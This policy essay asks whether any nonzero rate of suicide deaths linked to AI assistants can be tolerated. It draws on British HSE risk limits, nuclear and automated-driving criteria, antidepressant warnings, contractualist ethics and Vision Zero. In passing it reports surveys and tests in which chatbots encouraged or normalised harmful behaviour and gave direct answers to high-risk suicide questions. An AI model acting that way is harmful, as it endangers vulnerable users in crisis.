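HSE based these numbers on risks that people already lived with. It set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year, which was about the highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily faced. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't worry most people or change what they do. The numbers therefore reflect the risks British society was used to a few decades ago, but they don't show that it was right to accept those risks.

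HSE applies a stricter standard to new hazards. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the public's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large industrial plants in general. It also advises against most new housing near chemical plants where the risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year. Refusing permission for a house costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. By the same reasoning, a regulator could be stricter about a new feature of an assistant than about an existing one that millions of people rely on.

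The scheme is still in use. HSE's web page for *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated in July 2024, describes it as the approach inspectors take. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees Britain's nuclear sites, makes tolerability of risk central to its own framework.

#### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The main test in the tolerable region comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. A firm has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safeguard only if that burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

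For such comparisons, HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million in 2001. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a life is worth £1 million. If hiring more people to review flagged conversations would prevent five deaths a year, the benefit would be £5 million a year. A developer would have to hire the reviewers even if they cost somewhat more than that, but could probably refuse if they cost £500 million. HSE doesn't specify where between those amounts the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. It also ignores whether a firm can afford a measure, so a loss-making developer would have to meet the same standard.

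Firms must also follow established good practice, whatever their estimated risk. This requirement matters more than the upper limits, which HSE concedes "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related industries died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. If a regulator copied the scheme for assistants, most of the pressure on developers would come from good practice and the cost test. The cost test is not ready to use because nobody has measured how many deaths a given safeguard prevents. Good practice is not ready either, because there is no agreement even on how often an assistant should repeat a referral that the user has refused.

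#### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will be harmed. Societal risk covers harm to society as a whole, including the total number of deaths. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents at a single major industrial site. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements.

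This criterion fits assistants badly, because suicides would happen one at a time and in different places. But a faulty update can reach every user within days, and the resulting deaths would have a common cause even though nobody would see them as one accident.

HSE also acts on some risks that are low on average. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, who were often young. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, although deaths on such trips had been rare. In both cases vulnerable people depended on someone else's care, as a teenager does when confiding in an assistant.

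HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person who stands in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone living beside a plant. For assistants, choosing that person could matter more than choosing the limit. Suppose an assistant caused 800 deaths a year among 800 million users, or one in a million on average. If all of them occurred among four million users who were suicidal at some point that year, the risk to each of those users would be 1 in 5,000, which is twice the upper limit for the public. Keeping that group's risk to one in a million would mean at most four deaths a year.

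#### Limits on what can be measured

HSE has had to regulate some hazards without being able to count the deaths they caused. For most harmful substances in workplace air, there was too little evidence to say how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma, so HSE limited the exposure itself. If a substance had serious effects and no known safe level, HSE set the maximum exposure at a level that was reasonably practicable to achieve in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers also had to reduce exposure below that maximum if they reasonably could.

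This is a good precedent for setting a limit on dangerous replies to suicidal users rather than on deaths, since auditors can count the replies but mostly can't count the deaths. The analogy is weak in one respect, because less of a carcinogen in the air is almost certainly better, while an assistant could give fewer direct answers and still become less helpful to someone in danger.

### The American nuclear safety goal

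In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a fraction of the risks people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits cancer deaths from the plant's operation relative to cancer deaths from all other causes. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for reactor accidents was about 5 in 10 million a year. The policy influenced many of the NRC's decisions, although it wasn't a regulation.

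Nobody could check this goal by counting deaths. If 10,000 people lived near a plant that barely met it, we would expect one death every 200 years. Engineers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and combine those estimates into the probability of a fatal release. An AI developer would need a similar chain of estimates linking failures in an assistant's responses to deaths.

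A proportional goal would also give the least protection to the users most at risk of suicide, because it allows more deaths where the baseline rate is higher. At the world suicide rate, 0.1% of the baseline is 0.09 deaths per million users a year. For people who have made a suicide plan, whose suicide rate is roughly 1% a year at most, the allowance would be 10 per million, about 110 times as many. A regulator could avoid this by calculating the allowance from the general population's rate and applying it to everyone.

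### The European rule for automated driving

The European Commission's (2022) rules for fully automated vehicles require the vehicles to be free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. Manufacturers define their own criteria for judging this, but they must consider available information on accidents, the state of the technology, and the performance of competent and careful human drivers. In a footnote, the Commission suggests one possible criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each ran for 5,000 hours a year would average one death every two years.

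The regulation does not require automated cars to be safer than human drivers. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, published guidance on the rule. The guidance lets manufacturers use other measures, such as injuries or collisions, if they show that safety is no lower than that of similar services in the same environment. It adds that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

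The figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from overall EU accident data and, as the JRC points out, doesn't reflect what competent and careful drivers achieve. The data include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a vehicle that only matched the average would be more dangerous than a careful human. A standard for assistants would also have to choose between an average and a competent baseline. An assistant might do better than the average of what its users would otherwise have turned to, including nothing at all, and still do much worse than a competent listener.

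The guidance also describes ways to estimate very rare failures, such as running many simulated traffic scenarios and weighting each by how often it occurs on real roads. For assistants, comparable weights are mostly missing.

Another method is to break a failure into parts. If a crash happens only when two independent faults coincide, and each is present 1/10,000 of the time, both will be present 1/100,000,000 of the time. Testers could confirm the 1/10,000 rate for each fault far more easily than the combined rate. But the JRC allows this method only if the system's design shows that the faults are independent. An assistant's safeguards may well not be independent, for the reasons given earlier.

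### Benefit and risk in medicines

Medicines regulators judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, and have no general limit on deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how serious the illness is, what other treatments exist, how strong the evidence of benefit is, and whether doctors can manage the risks. A side effect that kills one patient in 1,000 might be tolerable in a cancer drug but would rule out a new headache pill.

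#### The antidepressant warning

The closest precedent for assistants is the regulation of antidepressants, which doctors prescribe to people already at raised risk of suicide. In 2003, British and American regulators became concerned about trials in which children and adolescents on these drugs seemed to have more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those on placebo. Companies had recorded such events inconsistently, so the FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing which patients had received an antidepressant.

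The FDA then pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, with more than 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour appeared in about 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on placebo. None of the patients died by suicide.

That last result offers little reassurance, because the trials were far too small to show whether the drugs caused or prevented deaths. If about 2,200 patients took a drug, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the death rate of 3/2,200, or about 1 in 730, over a few weeks of treatment. The difference between 4% and 2% is much better evidence, but those rates include suicidal thoughts as well as self-harm.

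In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants, but did not ban their use in children. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24 and added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

A later analysis by Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2007) estimated both the benefit and the harm of antidepressants in young patients. A regulator who looked only at the harm would have banned the drugs. In the depression trials, 61% of patients improved on a drug and 50% on placebo. Across all the conditions studied, suicidal thoughts or attempts were 0.7 percentage points more common on the drugs. So for every 1,000 depressed patients treated, about 110 more would improve, and roughly seven more would have suicidal thoughts or make an attempt.

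British regulators had much the same evidence but were stricter after weighing the benefits and risks of each drug. In December 2003 they advised doctors not to treat depression in under-18s with most of the newer antidepressants. They exempted fluoxetine because its trials showed a clearer benefit.

#### What the warning did

Researchers still disagree about whether the American warning reduced or increased suicides. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that prescriptions for young people had fallen by about 22% in both the United States and the Netherlands. Youth suicide had risen by 14% in the United States from 2003 to 2004, and by 49% in the Netherlands from 2003 to 2005. Critics replied that American prescriptions fell mostly after the boxed warning, too late to explain a rise in 2004. The Dutch increase was also based on only a few dozen deaths a year.

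Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) had better data, from the insurance records of about 2.5 million adolescents and young adults. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower than the earlier trend predicted, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% higher. They found no change in suicides. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data on self-harm showed no similar rise. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and sided with critics of the warnings. They concluded from the 11 strongest studies that young people had received less care for depression, and that poisonings and suicides had increased.

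The evidence that the warning reduced treatment is fairly strong, but the evidence that it increased deaths is weaker because it relies on trends that many other things could have affected. Still, no study has shown the fall in suicidal behaviour that the warning was meant to cause. The warning's effect depends largely on what young people got instead of a drug. Some may have had psychotherapy or closer monitoring, but many apparently got nothing. An alarming warning about assistants could have the same mixed effect, since some users would turn to better help and others to none.

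### The rules applied to 800 million users

The table shows how many attributable deaths each rule would allow among 800 million users, about 72,000 of whom would die by suicide each year anyway. It is an illustration, since none of these regulators has proposed applying its rule to assistants. For the driving criterion, it assumes each user spends an hour a week with the assistant.

| Rule | Rate | Deaths a year | Compared with the 72,000 |
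|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 80,000 | 111% |
| British benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 a year | 8,000 | 11% |
| EU criterion for automated driving | 1 per 10 million hours | 4,200 | 6% |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year | 800 | 1.1% |
| US nuclear safety goal | 0.1% of the existing risk | 72 | 0.1% |
| Medicines | No fixed rate | Depends on the benefit | – |

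At the British upper limit, the assistant could more than double its users' suicide rate, which would be unacceptable. HSE meant the limit to protect the few people most exposed to a hazard, not to apply to a case like this. If 500 people lived close enough to a plant to face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, one would expect a death every 20 years. The same individual risk across 800 million people would mean 80,000 deaths a year. HSE would also require any plant near the limit to reduce its risk further if it reasonably could, so a firm can't treat the limit as an allowance.

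The driving figure depends on how long people talk. It would fall from 4,200 deaths to about 700 if they talked for ten minutes a week instead of an hour. A developer could therefore get a larger allowance by keeping users talking longer, even though the extra time may do them no good, whereas extra driving usually gets people somewhere.

The number of deaths the American goal would allow depends on which existing risk the 0.1% is applied to. Applying it to suicides alone gives 72 deaths. If about 0.8% of users die each year from all causes, applying it to all deaths gives 6,400, almost ninety times as many. Using suicides seems closer to the spirit of the goal, which compares accidents with accidents and cancers with cancers.

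#### Consent

People accept much larger risks when they choose them. HSE put the risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times its limit for the public. The nuclear rules are strict partly because people living near a plant never agreed to the risk. Automated vehicles are a mixed case because passengers choose the risk but pedestrians don't.

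Users in crisis are probably more like people living near a nuclear plant than patients starting an antidepressant. They chose to open the assistant, but that may not justify a looser limit, because someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets has not knowingly agreed to take a risk in a crisis two years later. Teenagers and people who are acutely suicidal may also be unable to weigh the danger. A patient starting an antidepressant at least has a doctor who should explain the risk and watch for it.

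#### Benefit

A patient who takes a drug bears the risk of side effects but is also the person the drug may help. A nuclear plant supplies electricity to people across the country, while those nearby bear most of the risk from an accident. Assistants are closer to the nuclear plant because most of the benefit goes to people who want help with work or study, while nearly all the risk of suicide falls on a small group.

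A medicines regulator would therefore ask whether assistants do more good than harm for suicidal users themselves, and would give little weight to everyone else's convenience. HSE would give that convenience some weight in the tolerable region, but no amount of it could normally justify a risk above the upper limit. The medicines approach seems the fairest of these to the people at risk, but it also needs the most evidence, because someone would have to measure the benefit to suicidal users as well as the harm.

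#### Control

These rules also depend on someone being able to define and control the conditions of use. The European Commission requires manufacturers of automated vehicles to specify the conditions in which their systems may operate, including the type of road, the weather and the light. A vehicle that reaches the limits of those conditions must stop safely. A doctor can likewise keep control of a treatment by lowering the dose or seeing the patient again in a week.

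A general-purpose assistant has no comparable boundary. Its nearest equivalent to a safe stop would be to end the conversation, which could harm someone in a crisis. But a company can change the model for everyone within hours, which is more control than a drug manufacturer has over pills already sold. That is a reason for tighter limits on failures the company already knows about.

### Proposals for AI

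Writers on AI have begun to ask the same questions, though rarely about self-harm. Autonomous robots are the subject of van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, who argue that no system can match human values perfectly. They compare a robot with a playground, where designers can't prevent every fall but can lower the climbing frame and soften the ground. In their view, doing everything possible to reduce a risk doesn't make the remainder acceptable. It must also meet three conditions:

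- It is limited. There are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is, and how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are.
- It is justified. Developers can defend it publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress.
- It is modifiable. People can revise the judgement as conditions change.

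The first and third conditions are close to HSE's long-standing requirement that firms reduce and review risks in the tolerable region. The second goes beyond that requirement. Van Lier and colleagues stress that people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives. The popularity of assistants is therefore poor evidence that their risks are acceptable.

Suicide is a hard case for the first condition because, on this account, a low probability does not by itself make an irreversible harm acceptable. The proposal contains no numbers, so two people could apply it to the same assistant and disagree. Still, it fills a gap, because both the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, leave the meaning of acceptable risk largely open, as van Lier and colleagues point out.

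They also recommend introducing robots as a social experiment, in steps that developers can stop or reverse, and testing learned behaviour in public settings before allowing it in private ones. Chatbots, by contrast, went almost straight into private conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

Most proposals that give numbers concern catastrophes. In established industries, a limit usually combines how bad an outcome is with how often it may happen. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with the capability thresholds that AI companies use, which require stronger safeguards for a model that can do something dangerous, such as help with a weapon. These thresholds identify possible harm but don't measure how likely it is. They suit self-harm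 particularly poorly because a model needs no unusual ability to give a suicidal person a bad reply.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons into a common unit, the expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then adjust that difference for how people access the model. The harm is usually lower if the company restricts access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. A similar adjustment would make sense for self-harm, because the same models gave direct answers to high-risk questions about suicide far more often through the API than in consumer apps.

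The same formula works for AI assistants if the attempts are bad replies to users at risk and the chance of success is the chance that such a reply leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. The 70 deaths from 70,000 bad replies a year in the earlier illustration would fall just within the American nuclear goal. If one bad reply in 100 led to a death, there would be 700 deaths a year, nearly ten times the goal.

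Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cyberattacks but describe their inputs as illustrative. They decline to propose a number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. Anyone who used the formula to set a limit on self-harm today would have to guess its most important term, the chance that a bad reply leads to a death.

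## Whether any rate above zero can be defended

The case for stating a tolerable rate has four steps:

1. No safeguard works every time.
2. A developer that releases an assistant anyway accepts some rate of harm.
3. Nobody can challenge an unstated rate or compare it with the assistant's benefits.
4. The developer should therefore state the rate it accepts.

### From "some harm will happen" to "this much is tolerable"

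The first step is true of every assistant that researchers have tested thoroughly, and even harsh critics tend to grant it. Katherine Dee, writing for UnHerd (2025), calls the risks at ChatGPT's scale intolerable and says developers have a duty to redesign until the worst failures are "vanishingly rare". That standard still allows a rate above zero, though she doesn't give a number.

The second step is true only in a weak sense. A developer knows that some replies will be bad, but nobody has measured how often a bad reply leads to a death, so the developer has accepted a risk of unknown size rather than a particular rate. Foreseeing harm also differs from judging it acceptable. A hospital foresees that some surgical patients will get infections, but it can still investigate every infection as a failure.

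The third step supports measuring failure rates, which people need to compare two assistants, but a company could publish those rates without calling any of them tolerable. Setting a tolerable rate also commits the company in advance. Without that commitment, a company that measures a failure rate of 1% can decide afterwards that 1% is fine, and decide the same about 2% a year later. The argument therefore needs another premise, that someone should settle in advance when to act. This premise is plausible, but it supports only a limit or a trigger, and either could apply to dangerous replies instead of deaths.

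The riskiest step is inferring how much harm a developer may tolerate from how much it expects. Suppose a factory's machines kill ten workers a year, and a cheap guard would prevent nine of those deaths. The factory can expect ten deaths if it does nothing, but it may tolerate at most one, and even that one needs a defence. Likewise, an estimate that an assistant causes 70 deaths a year would not show how many to tolerate. We would also need to know what would have to be given up to prevent them, who benefits from the assistant and who bears the risk. A developer that sets its limit at its current model's rate has not considered any of these questions.

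### Whether a number permits deaths

One objection is that developers would treat a limit as an allowance. If a regulator tolerates 80 deaths a year and a developer thinks it causes 60, the developer has less reason to pay for preventing more. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar in a 2000 study of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see lateness as something they could pay for. Companies facing a limit on deaths may behave differently, but the study shows that attaching a number to a duty people took for granted can weaken it. A limit for assistants would therefore be hard to defend unless developers also had the British duty to keep reducing risk below it.

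Another objection is that nobody should trade lives for convenience. Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, makes this objection precise. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only on their own behalf. Small benefits to many people therefore never add up to outweigh one person's death. It would be wrong to kill someone to spare ten million others slight discomfort. On this view, a developer likewise could not defend a rate above zero by citing the time that hundreds of millions of users save at work.

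Taken strictly, the objection to any rate above zero would forbid far more than AI assistants. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, argues that principles that never allow harms to be added up would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks. Driving and building also kill people, and few would ban either. A more defensible version of the objection is that convenience can't excuse a death the developer could have prevented at modest cost.

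#### Taboo trade-offs

Many people find it offensive even to consider such a number. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a taboo trade-off as weighing a sacred value, such as a life, against money. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred. In the study, 228 participants read about a hospital director who could either pay $1 million for a five-year-old's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, the director had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver.

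On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at the director was 5.4 for spending the money elsewhere and 2.5 for saving the boy. Long deliberation lowered outrage from 4.4 to 3.2 when the choice was between two boys, but raised it from 3.2 to 4.5 when the choice was between a boy and money. Even a director who saved the boy drew more outrage after long thought (about 3.4) than after a quick decision (1.5).

A developer that carefully weighs deaths against convenience may therefore look worse than one that never thinks about it, and a jury might react the same way. Outrage at such weighing is a poor guide to policy, because a company would discover cheap ways to save lives by thinking carefully. But the outrage has some basis, since people who see a director hesitate for a long time over money may reasonably infer that the boy's life doesn't matter much to him.

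Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A developer could, for example, say that its limit balances lives against lives. This would be honest if a stricter safeguard would drive away people the assistant would have helped, but misleading if the real alternative was to hire more reviewers.

Some people also attribute the reaction to cases like Adam Raine's to a bias. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than equal numbers of statistical ones. The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Sympathy and callousness* reports that Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known donation experiment in 2024 and found no support for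 the effect. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists a second failed replication from the same year. People may have a better reason to care about individual cases, since they can learn how a safeguard failed from a chat log but not from a rate.

### Judging the risk beforehand or by its victims

Those who die never agreed to the risk, but it is unclear what they could have demanded. Suppose an assistant causes 80 deaths a year among 800 million users. The average user's annual risk is one in ten million, which most people would accept for a useful tool. But 80 people still die, and most of the benefit goes to others. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the risk by each user's chances beforehand or by what happens to those who die.

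Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view, which judges a choice by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the first. Parents thinking only of their own child would all choose the second. Frick concludes that we could justify this choice even to the children who die, because it gave each of them the best prospects.

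A rate above zero can pass this test if everyone exposed to the risk gains on balance, but it is unclear whether suicidal users do. If all 80 deaths fell among the four million suicidal users imagined earlier, each of them would face a risk of one in 50,000, and the benefit they get from everyday uses, such as help with spreadsheets, may not outweigh that risk.

A developer could make the problem seem to disappear by not finding out which users are suicidal, because every user would then appear to face the same tiny risk. Rüger's main objection to Frick explains what is wrong with this. Suppose one of 26 hostages will die unless the other 25 each suffer a minor but permanent injury. If we know who would die, contractualists say we must save that person. If we don't know, letting that person die gives each hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed. If escaping unharmed is worth 10, living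 with the injury 9.5 and dying 0, the expected value for each hostage is 9.62 if we let the person die and 9.52 if we don't. Frick's view therefore favours letting the person die, although only our knowledge has changed.

Frick allows such reasoning when finding out would require more than anyone could reasonably expect of us. Developers already scan conversations for suicidal intent, so they can't easily use that excuse. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weighing people's complaints by the objective risk they face instead of by what the decision maker knows. On that view, refusing to look would not help a developer justify the risk.

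Frick's view also affects how a developer should spend its safety budget. In another of Frick's examples, we can rescue one trapped miner or cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, whose claim is stronger than any other individual's, but concedes that we should reduce the others' risk instead if that would save enough lives. A developer faces a similar choice between hiring staff to help users in immediate danger and improving the model slightly for everyone.

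#### The victims' standpoint

Endörfer defends the later, *ex post* standpoint with the example of a farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. Full compensation would be $500,000, so the chance of receiving it is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. On the *ex ante* view, paying everyone 50 cents and the injured farmer nothing more would be just as good as compensating the farmer in full. Endörfer calls this callous. Free access to an assistant is rather like the 50 cents, because it gives everyone something of value but doesn't make up for the loss to the family of a user who died.

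Endörfer thinks we should generally prohibit a practice that will foreseeably kill someone if its benefits matter much less than a life, because nobody can compensate the dead. A death counts as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will die. With 800 million users, almost any rate meets that condition, since even a risk of one in 800 million per user would give a 63% chance of at least one death.

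But Endörfer makes an exception when lives are at stake on both sides. Ambulances that ignore traffic rules sometimes kill people, but saving more people than they kill can justify the practice. So Endörfer could accept a rate above zero if the assistant prevented more deaths than it caused, whereas Frick would ask whether the assistant improved the prospects of those at risk. On either view, the defence depends mainly on how much assistants help suicidal users, which nobody has measured well.

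### Lives saved and lives lost

The ambulance example assumes that lives saved can offset lives lost. To test this, imagine two assistants, each with 800 million users, of whom 72,000 would otherwise die by suicide in a year:

| Assistant | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Suicides in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | 71,900 |
| Involved | 600 | 500 | 71,900 |

Someone who cared only about the total number of deaths would be indifferent between the two assistants. Many people would prefer the cautious one, because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A driver who runs someone over has usually done something worse than a driver who doesn't stop to help a stranger. The families of the 500 could say that the involved assistant caused their deaths. But with the cautious assistant, 500 other people would die whom the involved one would have saved.

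The line between causing self-harm and failing to prevent it is blurry for assistants. An assistant that encourages a suicide attempt helps cause it, while one that leaves out a crisis line fails to prevent it. But if someone confides in an assistant for months instead of in friends, and it then misses a warning sign, it has both failed to help and taken the place of people who might have helped. A company that designed the assistant to keep users talking would bear more responsibility for this than a passing stranger would.

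It also matters whether the people who face the risk are the same people who could benefit. Suppose nobody can predict which of the four million suicidal users the assistant will help or harm. With the involved assistant, each user has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of being saved and a 1.25 in 10,000 chance of dying because of the assistant. The net gain is 0.25 in 10,000, the same as with the cautious assistant. These users might reasonably choose either, as a patient might choose between a mild drug and a stronger one with dangerous side effects.

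But suppose the 500 deaths were all among 400,000 suicidal teenagers, while the 600 people saved were all adults. Each of those teenagers would face an added 1 in 800 risk of death and get no protection in return. They could reasonably object even though the assistant saved more people than it killed.

Offsetting also can't excuse a failure that the developer could fix without losing the benefit. If the developer could prevent the 500 deaths and still save the 600 people, the lives saved would be no reason to leave the failure in place. The choice is harder if the fix makes the assistant less helpful. Suppose a more guarded version caused 200 deaths and prevented 250. It would cause 300 fewer deaths but prevent 350 fewer, so 50 more people would die overall. Lives saved should count when a fix would lead to other deaths like this, but not when it would only cost money.

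A developer that argues that the deaths its assistant prevents offset the deaths it causes should estimate each number separately, and should support its estimate of deaths prevented with better evidence than users' own accounts.

### Zero as a working goal

#### Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. The policy assumes that people will make mistakes and makes road and vehicle designers mainly responsible for ensuring those mistakes are survivable. For example, engineers put barriers between opposing lanes and lowered speed limits where cars meet pedestrians. A developer that followed this approach would assume that some users will hide a crisis or describe it misleadingly, and would try to limit the harm when the assistant still fails.

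Swedish road deaths fell 62%, from 541 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, according to *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, the annual statistics from the transport analysis agency Trafikanalys. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* puts Sweden's rate at 20 deaths per million people, the lowest in the EU. But road deaths in Great Britain also fell by more than half over roughly the same period, from about 3,600 to 1,600, and Britain had no national zero goal for most of that time. Sweden's road authority, Trafikverket, attributes the fall in deaths among car occupants to better roads and safer cars. It is hard to say how many of those improvements would have happened without Vision Zero.

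Some critics call a goal of zero irrational because nobody can reach it. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson replied in 2007 that a goal can still be rational if it guides and motivates people and they can measure their progress. Rune Elvik raised a more serious objection in 1999, arguing that eliminating road deaths in Norway could cost so much that deaths from other causes would rise by more than road deaths fell. For assistants, the equivalent danger is a safeguard so strict that it leaves people without help.

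#### Zero Suicide

The Zero Suicide programme grew out of work at the Henry Ford Health System in Michigan, which in 2001 set a goal of no suicides among its mental health patients. Edward Coffey, who led the work, reported that the suicide rate fell from 89 per 100,000 patients in 2000 to an average of 22 from 2002 to 2005. In 2009 there were no suicides. An American alliance for suicide prevention began spreading the approach to other health systems in 2012, with staff training, routine screening, treatment aimed directly at suicidal thoughts, and follow-up after patients leave care.

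These results are impressive but not conclusive. The starting rate came from a single year, which may have been unusually bad, and there was no randomised comparison group. In 2021 Layman and colleagues compared 110 clinics in New York State and found less suicidal behaviour among patients at clinics that followed the programme more closely, but those clinics may also have been better run in other ways. The results may not transfer to assistants either, since health system staff know their patients and can call them the next day.

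Coffey defended the goal of zero suicides by asking what other number would be right, and whose relatives it would include. The question is persuasive because it makes us think of statistical deaths as people we know, but it doesn't show that aiming for zero leads to the fewest deaths. Manne Sjöstrand and Nir Eyal argued in 2023 that a zero goal can do harm, for instance by encouraging too much compulsory care. Supporters reply that zero is a standard for the system as a whole, and that staff should learn from each death without blaming one another.

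Assistants would create a serious problem if they forced intervention on users. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used chatbots for emotional support. About one in five said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. If an assistant alerted the authorities whenever someone mentioned suicide, some of these people might tell nobody.

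#### A zero goal with a number

Road safety policy already combines a goal of zero deaths with interim targets above zero. Sweden aims to halve road deaths by 2030 from their 2017–2019 average, which means no more than about 133 deaths. The EU aims to halve road deaths by 2030 and approach zero by 2050, according to the Council of the EU. Few people seem to read Sweden's target as permission for 133 deaths, perhaps because it has a deadline and is a step towards a lower number.

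The numerical target also makes it easier to tell whether Sweden is falling behind than a vision of zero alone would. In its 2025 summary, the Swedish agency Trafikanalys (Transport Analysis, 2025) considered the 2030 target for road deaths realistic. A year later, its *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026) concluded that progress was too slow. In May 2026, Sweden published an action plan with more than 300 measures, according to SAFER (2026), a Swedish research centre that contributed to it.

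However, these numbers are goals rather than limits. Norway also has a zero vision, and aims to have no more than 350 people killed or seriously injured on its roads in 2030. Lokmat Times reports that the 2025 figure was over 600. Norway will not close its roads if it misses the target. A developer could go further by working towards zero while committing to withdraw a model if its rate of dangerous replies exceeds a stated limit. The goal and the limit conflict only if the developer treats staying within the limit as success.

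A target of zero still requires a decision about which deaths to count. Sweden includes suicides in its target for rail deaths but excludes them from its target for road deaths. A developer could similarly get closer to zero by defining fewer deaths as its responsibility. An audit also couldn't prove that the developer had reached zero. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a random sample of n conversations shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

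### Users whom an average can hide

An assistant can meet a strict average limit while exposing some users to much more risk. The earlier limit of 80 attributable deaths a year among 800 million users is an average risk of one in 10 million. If 40 of those deaths fell among 40 million minors, their risk would be one in a million, ten times the average. The other users' risk would be about one in 19 million, and the assistant would still meet the limit. Counting deaths separately for each group would reveal the difference. Swedish road statistics already include a separate count for minors, and nine of the 203 people who died in 2025 were under 18.

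Varadarajan and colleagues found a similar problem in users' reports. Three quarters of participants said chatbots were often or very often helpful, and 3% said they were often or very often harmful. Participants who had been suicidal in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more reliance on chatbots and more harmful experiences.

The researchers also asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44% reported at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with such thoughts and 90% of the 21 people who had recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital. These differences are a good reason not to judge an assistant by its average user. They don't show that the chatbots made anyone suicidal, because people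 in crisis may have different conversations or remember bad replies better.

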